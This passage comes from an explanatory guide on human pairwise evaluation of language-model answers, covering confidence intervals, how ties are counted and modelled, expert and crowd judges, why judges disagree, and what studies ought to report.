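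Judgements can also depend on one another in less obvious ways. When a judge ranks five texts, the ranking yields ten pairs, and misreading one text affects four of them. Lopez notes that judges in the translation contests saw consecutive sentences from the same document, and some systems probably suited particular documents. Bakshi and colleagues found that the variance in the larger set of Chatbot Arena votes was 1.71 times what their model predicts for independent votes, which would make standard errors about 31% larger. Some of the excess may come from faults in the model.

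A method called the bootstrap can allow for these connections, provided the evaluator resamples whole questions instead of single verdicts. For 100 questions, the steps are:

1. Draw a question at random, put it back, and repeat until there are 100. Some questions will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each question drawn, take all its verdicts, from every judge and on every pair of systems.
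3. Calculate the win rates or Bradley-Terry strengths from these verdicts.
4. Repeat the first three steps 1,000 times, then discard the 25 lowest and 25 highest results for each system. The remaining range is a 95% confidence interval.

To compare two systems, the evaluator should calculate the difference between their scores in each of the 1,000 rounds. Checking whether their separate intervals overlap is less accurate, because both systems answered the same questions.

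Resampling the judgements repeatedly and recording each system's rank each time gives a range of plausible ranks. Koehn did this for a French-to-English contest with 15 systems and about 13,000 judgements. The top system ranged from first to third, and only the last-placed system was clearly separate from the rest. Koehn resampled individual judgements, so the true uncertainty may be greater.

Resampling questions shows how much the result might change with other questions, but not with other judges. If dozens of judges took part, the evaluator can resample them too, but if the same three judged everything, the evaluator cannot calculate what a different three would have preferred.

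## What to do with ties

Win rates and strengths are easiest to calculate when every comparison has a winner, but many end in ties. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, analysed 1.37 million votes from Chatbot Arena, 20.4% of which were ties. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found that ties made up 30–40% of each of three smaller collections from the same project. With that many ties, a win rate can be 60% under one counting rule and 69% under another.

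### Four things a tie can mean

Judges declare ties for quite different reasons:

| What the judge means | Example | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers are equally good | Both explain the biscuit and the bread without errors | The question is too easy to separate the systems |
| Both are equally bad | Both say only that sugar melts | Neither system can answer the question |
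| They differ, but it balances out | One explains only the biscuit, the other only the bread | The systems may have different strengths |
| "I can't tell" | They give different percentages for monocytes, and the judge doesn't know which is right | The judge needs a golden answer or more expertise |

Judges who can't tell which answer is better are a particular problem for correctness, because they may declare a tie even when one answer is plainly wrong. This may be why, when Krishna and colleagues compared two settings of one system, their volunteers declared more ties on correctness than on coherence. Other ties are real because neither answer contains an error, but readers can't distinguish the two kinds from the verdict alone.

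Fluency is different because judges can assess it from the text alone. A tie on fluency usually means both answers read well and the difference is too slight to matter. The number of ties therefore depends largely on how strongly the instructions discourage them.

When the golden answer has only a few key points, such as five, two answers will often contain the same number of them and tie exactly on completeness. A higher tie rate on one criterion than on another therefore doesn't show that the systems are closer on the first.

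Ties also depend on the question. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label 3,000 questions from Chatbot Arena for difficulty and subjectivity, each from 0 to 5. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. Most systems can answer a very easy question, and an objective one often has a single right answer that both systems give. An evaluator with too many ties can therefore switch to harder questions before changing the form.

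### Whether to allow ties

One argument for making judges choose is that those who are tired or in a hurry can use a tie to avoid a difficult decision. Another is that people often have a slight preference that they wouldn't record if they could declare a tie. Forced choices can also be more consistent, as they were in Hui and Berberich's data on web documents.

On the other hand, *Some aspects of paired-comparison experiments*, a thesis on the statistics of such tests, notes that judges often have no preference. Forcing them to choose only adds noise if they guess at random, but it is worse if their guesses follow something irrelevant, such as length.

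Suppose two systems, X and Y, are equally good. Judges see no difference in 40 of 100 pairs and split the other 60 evenly. X always writes the longer answer, and when judges have to guess, they pick the longer one 70% of the time. X then wins 30 + 28 = 58 comparisons. If judges could declare ties, and each tie counted as half a win, X would score 50%.

Many evaluators compromise by allowing ties but discouraging them. In *MAUVE*, Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers compare continuations of web texts, with five options from "definitely A" to "definitely B". The researchers told them to use the tie option "extremely sparingly", for no more than one pair in ten on any question. This keeps people from overusing it, but it also sets the highest acceptable tie rate before anyone has read the texts. If 30% of the pairs are equal, judges who obey the limit have to guess on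 two-thirds of those pairs.

*PARIKSHA* allows annotators to choose a tie only "If you are not able to analyse or both are blunders or garbage", so a tie could mean either that both systems failed or that the annotator couldn't judge them. An evaluator would want to separate these cases. The researchers also recorded a tie when three annotators gave three different verdicts, so some ties reflect disagreements in which only one annotator chose a tie.

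Even so, when annotators in that study had marked both answers as containing invented information, they preferred one in 53% of comparisons. GPT-4 did so in 87%, although its instructions allowed ties more freely, whenever two answers were equally good or both bad. One such answer can be worse than the other, so choosing isn't necessarily a mistake. But a developer who saw only the winner wouldn't learn that both answers contained invented information.

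Separate options for "both good" and "both bad" solve that problem with almost no extra effort. Chatbot Arena, for example, has offered visitors one button for a tie and another for two bad answers. The two verdicts count the same in a win rate, but a system with many "both bad" verdicts needs different work from one with many "both good" verdicts.

Graded options, such as "A is slightly better", let judges record a weak preference without overstating it. The strength of the preference doesn't have to affect the score. Pillutla and colleagues counted "slightly" and "definitely" the same, and so did *Command A*.

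The best set of options therefore depends on the criterion. For fluency, a graded choice with few ties does little harm, since judges can see what they are comparing. For correctness, it makes more sense to allow ties freely and add an "I can't tell" option, so that the evaluator can send those pairs to someone who knows the subject.

### Half a point, or nothing

Suppose judges compare systems X and Y on 100 questions. X wins 36, Y wins 16, and 48 are ties.

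If each tie counts as half a win, X's win rate is (36 + 24) / 100 = 60%. If the evaluator discards the ties, it is 36 / 52 = 69%, and X's lead grows from 20 percentage points to 38 on the same verdicts. The effect can be far larger when most verdicts are ties. With two wins, one loss and 97 ties, X scores 50.5% under the first rule and 67% under the second.

Discarding ties doesn't strengthen the evidence that X is better. It raises the standard error from about 3.5 percentage points, with each tie counted as half a win, to about 6.4, because fewer comparisons remain. Either way, the win rate is about three standard errors above 50%.

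The 69% is how often judges prefer X when they have a preference, while the 60% also accounts for the many times they have none. Evaluators can report either if they say which it is, but readers can't compare a 69% from one study with a 60% from another without knowing how each study treated ties. Publishing the numbers of wins, losses and ties lets readers compare studies on the same basis.

The same applies to comparing criteria within one study. If judges declare ties on half the pairs for correctness but only a tenth for fluency, discarding ties will exaggerate the lead on correctness much more than the lead on fluency.

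Pillutla and colleagues used a third rule and assigned each tie to A or B at random. On average this gives the same score as counting a tie as half a point for each, but it adds noise. With 48 ties in 100 comparisons, the random assignment alone would typically move the win rate by about 3.5 points up or down. Their limit of one tie in ten kept this noise small, but using half points avoids it.

### Models that include ties

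The Bradley-Terry model does not allow for ties, so evaluators who use it have to convert or discard them first. Agresti (1992) lists extensions by Glenn and David (1960), Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970) that handle ties directly.

Davidson's model gives each system a strength, s, and adds a single number, v, for how readily judges declare ties:

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j + v × √(s_i × s_j))

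P(tie) = v × √(s_i × s_j) / (s_i + s_j + v × √(s_i × s_j))

If v is 0, ties never happen and this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The results for X and Y fit strengths of 9 and 4 with v equal to 2. The square root of 9 × 4 is 6, so the denominator is 9 + 4 + 2 × 6 = 25. X then wins 9 / 25 = 36% of comparisons, Y wins 4 / 25 = 16%, and 12 / 25 = 48% are ties.

The model can also predict the results of other comparisons. Two equally strong systems would tie in 50% of comparisons, since v / (2 + v) = 0.5. X would tie with a much weaker system, of strength 1, in 38%. Ties become only slowly rarer as the gap in strength widens.

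Rao and Kupper's model works from a threshold. A judge perceives some difference between the two answers and declares a tie if it is too small. The formula for a win is

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + t × s_j)

where t is at least 1, and a larger t means a higher threshold. This model can match X and Y's results exactly too, with t at about 3.1, but it makes X only 1.7 times as strong as Y, compared with 2.25 times in Davidson's. Strengths from the two models are therefore not comparable.

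They differ because each model implies something different about what judges would have done if they had been forced to choose:

| Method | X's share of the 48 ties if judges had to choose | X's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half a point for each tie | 50% | 60% |
| Rao and Kupper's model | 57% | 63% |
| Davidson's model, or discarding ties | 69% | 69% |

Counting a tie as half a point for each answer assumes that judges who declare a tie have no preference. Davidson's model implies that, if forced to choose, they would favour X as often as judges who chose freely. Rao and Kupper's model falls between these two, because a judge who perceives a difference below the threshold still leans slightly one way. An evaluator could find out which assumption is closest to the truth by asking everyone who declares a tie which answer they would pick if they had to.

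Counting a tie as half a win for each side is usually good enough for a ranking. If every pair of systems meets equally often, this method puts them in the same order as Davidson's model does. *Extended Bradley-Terry models* (2010), a set of slides on statistical software, describes it as a crude alternative to modelling ties.

When Ameli and colleagues fitted both models to the votes for 129 chatbots, the errors on ties exceeded 10%. Each model uses a single number for the tendency to tie, but some pairs of systems tie more often than others of similar strength, perhaps because their answers resemble each other. When the researchers let this tendency vary from pair to pair, the errors fell by a factor of about 100. The order of the top chatbots stayed much the same under all the models they compared. Modelling ties therefore helps an evaluator predict how often two systems will tie, but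 matters less for finding the best system.

### Whether ties show that systems are equal

Rating systems that update after each vote usually treat a tie as a sign that two systems are closer than their ratings suggest, so they lower the higher rating and raise the lower one. Tang and colleagues tested whether this helps. They went through the votes in order, predicted each result from the ratings so far, then updated the ratings either after every vote or only after votes with a winner.

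Ignoring ties improved the predictions slightly, even though the results to be predicted still included ties. Across four rating systems, the average relative gain ranged from 0.5% to 3%. For one collection, the accuracy of a Bradley-Terry rating rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made almost no difference, so the improvement didn't come from using fewer votes.

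Tang and colleagues also found that ties were about as common between systems with similar ratings as between systems with different ones. Ties were rarer, by 4–11%, only in the tenth of comparisons with the largest rating gaps. They conclude that ties depend more on the question than on whether the systems are equal.

The second finding may be compatible with Davidson's model. The model predicts a tie rate of 50% for two equal systems and 48% for X and Y, even though X wins more than twice as often as Y. It would therefore predict a nearly flat tie rate if most of the gaps on the leaderboard are modest.

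These results also don't justify leaving ties out of a published win rate. Ignoring ties when updating a rating can make the rating a better predictor, but a reader who sees that X wins 69% of the time will probably assume that it wins 69 of 100 comparisons, when it wins 36.

### How ties affect agreement

If one judge prefers A and another declares a tie, they disagree less than if the second had preferred B, but simple percentage agreement counts both cases as complete disagreement.

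In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, two experts agreed on 55.0% of pairs by this strict measure. The paper reports 82.9% if a tie against a winner earns half credit. Half credit can't give 82.9%, because even if all the remaining 45% of pairs were a tie against a winner, it would add only 22.5 points, for a total of 77.5%. Full credit would explain the figure. The experts would then have chosen opposite winners in 17.1% of pairs and disagreed about whether there was a winner at all in another 27.9%, which would make the second kind of disagreement more common.

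Other studies of long research reports report agreement rates of 68% to 84%. Hwang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to their strict treatment of ties.

Half credit rewards judges who avoid choosing. If one judge declares a tie in 30% of pairs and another declares a tie in every pair, the second judge earns full credit on 30% of pairs and half credit on the other 70%, for a total of 65%, without reading any of the answers. It is safer to report the strict figure along with the share of pairs in which the judges chose opposite winners.

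### Automatic judges and ties

Fan and colleagues allowed ties in *LFQA-E* because two answers often covered the golden answer about equally well and differed only in inessential material. Language models rarely called these pairs ties, although their instructions allowed it. Of the seven models tested on pairs that people had judged to be ties, GPT-4o agreed most often, but on only 9.2% of the English pairs and 14.6% of the Chinese ones. DeepSeek-V3 agreed on 1.8% of the English pairs. Picking one of the three verdicts at random would have matched about 33%.

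A study that drops ties before testing an automatic judge would miss this failure. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, found the same flaw in tests of automatic measures for translation. In their example, people judge four of six translations equally good and the other two different in quality from those four and from each other, so six of the 15 pairs are ties.

| | First measure | Second measure |
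|---|---|---|
| Scores | Gives the first four the same score, but puts the other two in the wrong order | Gives all six different scores, and puts the last two in the right order |
| Pairs judged correctly, including ties | 14 of 15 (93%) | 9 of 15 (60%) |
| Result if the pairs that people tied don't count | 0.78 | 1.00 |

The last row comes from three formulas that the organisers of a yearly translation competition used between 2010 and 2020. All three give the second measure a perfect score, although it misses every tie. Deutsch and colleagues recommend scoring a measure by the share of all pairs it gets right, including ties.

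This creates a new difficulty for measures that produce scores with many decimal places, because two such scores are almost never equal. The remedy is to count a pair as a tie if its two scores differ by less than a threshold. Deutsch and colleagues try every possible threshold and keep the one that best matches the human verdicts. Hwang and colleagues choose a threshold that makes the automatic scores produce ties about as often as the experts did. Their method uses only the number of human ties, not which pairs were tied, so it is less likely to overstate how well the measure agrees with the human verdicts.

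An evaluator can use the same approach to turn people's separate ratings of two answers into a side-by-side verdict. But a threshold that works well for one set of answers may not suit another. The share of ties among Chinese-to-English translations rose from 23% in one year's data to 41% in the next, and the best threshold for one year worked poorly for the other.

When ties are very common, even a useless measure can look good. In the English-to-German data, human scores were tied for 53% of pairs, mostly because neither translation had any errors. A measure that called every pair a tie was right 53.4% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the best real measure. Deutsch and colleagues therefore also suggest checking separately how well a measure finds ties and how well it picks winners.

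## Who judges, and how far judges agree

Ties account for only some of the disagreement between judges. Two people can also prefer opposite answers, even if both know the subject well. Xu and colleagues studied how often this happens among experts.

### Experts in seven fields

Xu and colleagues hired 13 people through the freelancing site Upwork, each with at least a bachelor's degree in one of seven fields. They took 20 questions for each field from Reddit. The experts compared a popular human answer with one from text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, for 75 of the 140 questions, and with a less popular human answer for the other 65.

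The experts had to pick a winner and then explain their choice in a paragraph, though they could mark the choice as difficult. They spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question and were paid $3.25 per question. Every expert judged all 20 questions in their field, which produced 260 judgements.

| Field | Experts | Preferred the model to the human | Preferred the more popular human answer | Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) |
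|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3 | 53% | 77% | 0.52 |
| Physics | 2 | 65% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Chemistry | 1 | 50% | 70% | – |
| Economics | 2 | 90% | 60% | 0.40 |
| Law | 1 | 90% | 60% | – |
| Technology | 1 | 60% | 40% | – |
| History | 3 | 24% | 80% | 0.65 |

Xu and colleagues report that experts preferred the model's answers 61.8% of the time. This is the average of the seven percentages, so the law expert's ten judgements count as much as the historians' 45. Pooling all 145 judgements gives the model 78 wins, or 54%, which is too close to half to show a preference. The model is now outdated, and the study is more useful for what it shows about the judges.

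The kappas are moderate, and each is based on only 20 pairs. If the experts chose A and B about equally often, a kappa of 0.50 means that the two physicists disagreed on five pairs, and 0.40 means that the two economists disagreed on six, a difference of one pair between the fields. Chemistry, law and technology had no second expert, so agreement could not be measured there.

Xu and colleagues argue that these disagreements don't mean one expert judged badly. One question, for example, asked how a loudspeaker can produce several frequencies at once. One of the two answers compared sound to ocean waves that combine into a new pattern. One physicist rejected that answer because ocean waves and sound waves move differently, while the other preferred it because the comparison made the explanation easy to picture.

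### What experts notice

Xu and colleagues also compared 50 of the experts' explanations with 50 from the people who had judged WebGPT's answers. The experts mentioned factuality in 36 explanations and the WebGPT judges in 20. The experts based their choice on completeness in 12 explanations and the WebGPT judges in 6. The WebGPT judges more often based their choice on conciseness or specific detail, which are easier to assess without knowing the subject. Both groups most often gave ease of understanding as the deciding factor.

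The difference in factuality is too large to be due to chance, but with only 50 explanations in each group, the difference in completeness could be. Expertise may not be the only cause of these differences. The experts' form included instructions to look for factual errors and for parts of the question that an answer had missed. The experts also had to write an explanation, while the WebGPT judges could skip theirs. The experts' explanations averaged 174 words and the WebGPT judges' averaged 46, so the experts had more room to give reasons. The two groups also judged different questions and different models.

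OpenAI had trained the WebGPT judges, whom Xu and colleagues call crowdworkers, and most of them had degrees, as the experts did. The main difference was that the experts had studied the subject of the question.

A degree in the subject doesn't guarantee a sound verdict. A biology expert compared two answers about why people go bald on top but not at the sides, and preferred the model's because it gave two causes, hormones and exposure to the sun. The expert noted that both answers left out genetics. Sunlight isn't an established cause of this kind of baldness, so a doubtful claim may have made the model's answer seem more complete.

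Expertise is also a matter of degree, so *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* separated near-experts from deep experts. Even specialists can disagree about something as simple as whether an answer states a particular claim. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), experts reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53 on this question and 0.49 when they chose between three labels. Both fell below the minimums of 0.80 and 0.667 that the researchers had set in advance.

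### Judgements from a crowd

If experts are expensive and still disagree, many cheaper judges might work better. Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025), in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, collected 47,320 judgements from 420 workers on Prolific, a site that recruits people for online studies. A RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) system searches for documents and then writes an answer from them.

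The researchers used 65 search topics. For each one, they had three answers by people and three by GPT-4o, all about 250 words long. They compared every pair of answers on the same topic and showed about a third of the pairs a second time with the sides reversed, which made 1,352 pairs. Five workers judged each pair on seven questions. They said which answer

- better answers the query
- is easier to follow
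- has a more consistent style
- looks at more aspects of the topic
- explains things in more detail
- is clearer about how different views fit together
- is better overall.

Workers could declare a tie on every question except the last.

At first, the workers hardly agreed, with an average alpha of 0.19 over the seven questions. The researchers then used a program called MACE to estimate each worker's competence from the pattern of everyone's verdicts, and removed roughly the lowest-scoring quarter. They also set aside the pairs in which most of the seven questions had no majority verdict, about a fifth of the total.

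| Judgements included | Average alpha |
|---|---|
| All workers, all pairs | 0.19 |
| Without the lowest-scoring workers | 0.41 |
| Without those workers or the hardest pairs | 0.48 |
| Ratings of one answer at a time, without the lowest-scoring workers | 0.21 |

The last row comes from a smaller test in which workers rated 47 answers on a four-point scale. After the same correction, their agreement was about half that of the workers who compared pairs.

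Gienapp and colleagues consider the corrected judgements reliable, but removing people who often disagree with the rest raises agreement whether or not those people were wrong. Removing the pairs that people disagreed about also raises it. Suppose four of five workers are impressed by a confident answer and the fifth notices that it is false. If this happens often, the careful worker will look incompetent. An evaluator who hires a similar crowd should expect agreement closer to 0.19 before any corrections.

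The researchers checked for this kind of shared failure by judging 30 of the hardest pairs themselves. Their alpha was 0.03, and the crowd's alpha on the hardest pairs was −0.07, so these pairs seem to be hard for everyone. The check doesn't show whether experts would have agreed with the crowd on the other four-fifths of the pairs, where the crowd usually had a majority.

The workers' speed is another reason to be cautious about their judgements. The average worker took 25 minutes for 15 pairs, which is 100 seconds per pair to read about 500 words and answer seven questions. The researchers rejected anyone who took less than ten minutes. They estimated that a fast reader working at that limit would read about half of each answer.

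Even so, the workers' answers to the seven questions were only partly correlated. Correlations between questions ranged from 0.18 to 0.57, with the highest between covering more aspects and giving more detail. Agreement was about the same whichever answer was on the left.

The crowd study cost about $2.70 per pair, including fees and pilot tests, for five workers and seven questions. Xu and colleagues paid one expert $3.25 for one overall verdict and an explanation. Crowd workers give far more verdicts for the money, but an evaluator who needs only one well-informed verdict per pair may save little by using them.

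### Why the crowd didn't judge correctness

Gienapp and colleagues left out factual correctness and agreement with sources because judges would have had to compare each answer closely with its sources. Each writer had 20 passages to draw on, so a proper check could have taken much longer than 100 seconds.

The paper's "topical correctness" criterion is based on which answer better answers the query, so it measures something closer to relevance. An answer that invents a cause of baldness could win on all seven questions, so the study provides no evidence that crowds can tell true answers from false ones.

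The completeness results are similarly limited because the workers had no golden answer. They could judge which answer covered more aspects of a topic, but not whether it covered the necessary ones. Crowd workers are a reasonable choice for judging style and clarity, but to judge correctness and completeness they would need at least a good golden answer, and technical subjects may still need experts. In *LFQA-E*, annotators with both a background in the subject and a golden answer reached a kappa of about 0.65.

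### Whether the method changes the result

Popp and colleagues tested how much the method of judging matters by giving 20 people the same eight texts. Five people used each of four methods: comparing the texts in pairs, choosing the best and worst of four, answering yes or no to whether a text met each criterion, and rating each text from 1 to 5. As two further methods, the researchers collected written comments and interviewed everyone.

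The texts were eight answers to the question "Why are listening tests conducted?", based on a paragraph from a company website. The researchers chose one good answer and one bad answer from each of four models. The table shows how the models ranked overall.

| Model | Pairs | Best and worst of four | Yes or no | Rating from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
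| Luminous Base | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Mistral 7B | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

(The paper's text puts Mistral last under every method, but its own scores put Mistral second when people chose the best and worst of four.)

GPT-4 came first every time because its bad answer was still decent. The bad answer from Luminous Base was just the letters A to E. The changes in rank below first place may reflect the judges rather than the methods, because a different group of only five people used each method. Popp and colleagues say they had too few judges to compare the models meaningfully.

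Rating was the fastest method, at 26 minutes, and comparing pairs was the slowest, at 61. The researchers estimated that a full study of the eight texts would cost €69 with ratings and €2,297 with pairs. Much of the difference arises because each judge had 28 pairs to compare and had to return to the same texts repeatedly. When an evaluator compares two systems on many questions, each judge needs to read each answer only once, whether rating or comparing.

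The interviews may be more useful than the rankings. Judges had trouble telling readability from fluency and comprehensibility from understandability, even when given definitions. Nine of the 20 judges found it difficult to decide whether a text was honest, partly because they couldn't know what the writer intended. Some were also unsure whether to compare an answer with the question or with the original paragraph. Judges often needed a supervisor to explain, so judges working alone online would have had to guess. They also rarely used the box for written comments unless someone reminded them.

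### Why judges disagree

When two judges choose different answers, it is tempting to conclude that one of them made a mistake. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers about problems with human labels. They distinguish mistakes from unclear instructions, missing information and differences in values. Here is how these causes might look in a comparison of long answers:

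| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | A judge overlooks the claim that sugar melts at room temperature | Training, a second look, or more judges |
| Vague wording | One judge takes "more complete" to mean more topics, the other more detail | Rewrite the question and judge again |
| Missing information | Neither judge knows what share of white blood cells are monocytes | Provide a golden answer or find an expert |
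| Different values | One physicist wants accuracy, the other a helpful comparison | Ask about each quality separately and report the split |

Harvey and colleagues add a fifth problem, which is that a crowdworker may let a chatbot choose the better answer. The evaluator has to exclude such a verdict even if it happens to be right, because it isn't a human judgement.

People who compare chatbot responses often differ in taste. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two collections in which several people had judged each pair of responses. Judges had clearly conflicting preferences in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely causes, allowing more than one per pair. The table leaves out disputes over a model's refusal to answer.

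| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reasonable meaning | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreements came from individual preferences rather than mistakes by the judges. However, they inferred the causes from the responses instead of asking the judges. If two responses differ in length and one contains a subtle error, a researcher who misses the error will attribute the disagreement to length. Also, many of the requests were for things like recipes or poems, where taste matters more than in an explanation of blood clots.

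### How to tell the causes apart

The simplest way to tell mistakes from real disagreement is to ask judges for their reasons. *VariErr NLI* (2024) had annotators label whether one sentence follows from another, explain their labels, and then check them again. If a judge no longer accepts their own verdict, it was probably a mistake. Judges who still disagree after reading each other's reasons probably read the question differently or want different things from an answer.

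An evaluator can also have judges repeat some pairs a few weeks later. If two judges have the same preferences and differ only through random slips, they should agree with each other about as often as each agrees with their own earlier verdicts. If each repeats 90% of their verdicts but they agree with each other on only 75% of pairs, slips can't explain all of their disagreement. Judges who remember their first verdicts will look more consistent than they are, so the second session shouldn't follow too soon.

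Few researchers run this test. Harvey and colleagues cite a survey of more than 80,000 papers on language technology, only 56 of which reported it.

### Choosing a remedy

Training helps with mistakes judges make by not following the procedure, such as stopping after the first few key points. It can't teach them what a vague question means unless the evaluator has decided that first. Harvey and colleagues describe managers who treated widespread disagreement as bad work and refused to pay the people responsible. The task itself was probably unclear, so replacing those people wouldn't have helped.

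More judges help if their mistakes are random. If each judge has a 70% chance of choosing the right answer, independently of the others, the majority of three judges will be right 78% of the time and the majority of five 84%. But if an error is so easy to miss that each judge has only a 40% chance of choosing the right answer, the majority of three will be right 35% of the time and the majority of five only 32%, even though the extra judges make the verdict look more certain.

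*Beyond Consensus* (2026) distinguishes random from systematic variation between judges. Systematic differences, such as those between beginners and specialists, don't cancel out when more people judge, so the result depends on the mix of judges.

Adjudication means that someone makes the final decision on a disputed pair, or that the judges discuss it until they agree. This works well when there is a fact to check, such as the normal share of monocytes. When the dispute is about whether accuracy matters more than a helpful comparison, the adjudicator only adds one more preference. Discussion can let the most confident judge win, so the evaluator should record the original verdicts and measure agreement before the discussion starts.

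It is less clear what to do when judges have different values. Harvey and colleagues suggest clearer instructions. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) instead recommends recording and analysing disagreements that come from people's beliefs and experiences. The choice depends on whose preferences the evaluator wants to know. A hospital can reasonably tell judges to put accuracy first, because it has already decided what its patients need. But if an evaluator wants to know what the public prefers, telling judges what to value would defeat the purpose.

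When judges disagree, the report should show how they split as well as the win rate. The win rate is 50% whether ten judges all declare a tie or divide five to five. Unanimous ties suggest that the answers are interchangeable, while an even split may mean that each answer suits a different group of readers. Asking judges about separate qualities can show why they disagree. For example, two physicists who prefer different answers might both say that answer A is more accurate and answer B is easier to follow.

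### What researchers usually report

Readers can't tell which kind of disagreement affected a study unless the study describes its judges, instructions and verdicts. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examines how often studies do this, using 284 papers from major language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. All of the papers used people to evaluate long text, in tasks such as dialogue, summarisation and question answering, and 22% used pairwise comparison.

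| What the paper reports | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| The qualities that people judged | 98% |
| The number of items judged | 85% |
| The number of judges | 77% |
| The instructions or guidelines | 52% |
| Agreement between judges | 46% |
| How the researchers resolved disagreements | 31% |
| Pay | 29% |
| The judging form or its code | 28% |
| How many items the agreement figure rests on | 17% |
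| A standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval | 9% |
| A power analysis to choose the sample size | 0% |

Half the papers reported seven or fewer of the 20 details on Mei and colleagues' list, and none reported them all. The researchers gave credit for even a brief mention of a detail, so the real gaps are probably larger. A few of the details don't apply to every study, though. For example, an agreement figure may be unnecessary if the judges reached every verdict together.

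Papers that reported these numbers used a median of three judges and 170 items. If those items were independent comparisons between two systems, 170 of them would give an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of about 61%. A typical study could therefore easily miss a modest improvement.

The audit also relied on human judgement. On a trial set of five papers, the three trained readers matched the lead researchers on 81% of yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.51. The paper also includes a sample paragraph showing how to report a study briefly, which uses the audit as its example but gives figures of 73% and 0.54 for the same kind of question. The discrepancy barely affects the findings, but it shows how hard it can be to verify an agreement figure without the underlying verdicts.

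Mei and colleagues found no obvious improvement in papers that used human verdicts as the standard for automatic judges.

### What others need to repeat a study

The audit's list covers human evaluation in general. For a side-by-side study of long answers, another team would need to know:

- where the questions came from, how the researchers chose them and why they chose that number
- the exact version of each system, its settings, and any changes to the answers, such as removing citations
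- how the researchers paired the answers, hid their sources and assigned the sides
- the full instructions, including the wording and order of the questions, the definition of each criterion and the options for a tie
- who wrote and checked the golden answers, whether judges could see them, and what judges were to do about true statements that the golden answers lacked
- how many people judged, how the researchers recruited, trained and paid them, and what they knew about the subject
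- how many people judged each pair, how long they took and what else they could consult
- which judges or verdicts the researchers excluded, and whether they set the rule before seeing the results
- the wins, losses and ties on each criterion, with confidence intervals that allow for several verdicts on the same question
- agreement on each criterion before any exclusions or discussion, the formula used, and the number of pairs it covers
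- how the researchers resolved disagreements and combined the verdicts.

Most of this fits in an appendix. The most useful addition is a file with every individual verdict, an anonymous code for each judge, and the questions and answers. Another team can then count the ties differently, restore the excluded judges or have new people judge the same pairs. If the new verdicts differ, both teams can look up the disputed answers and the judges' reasons.
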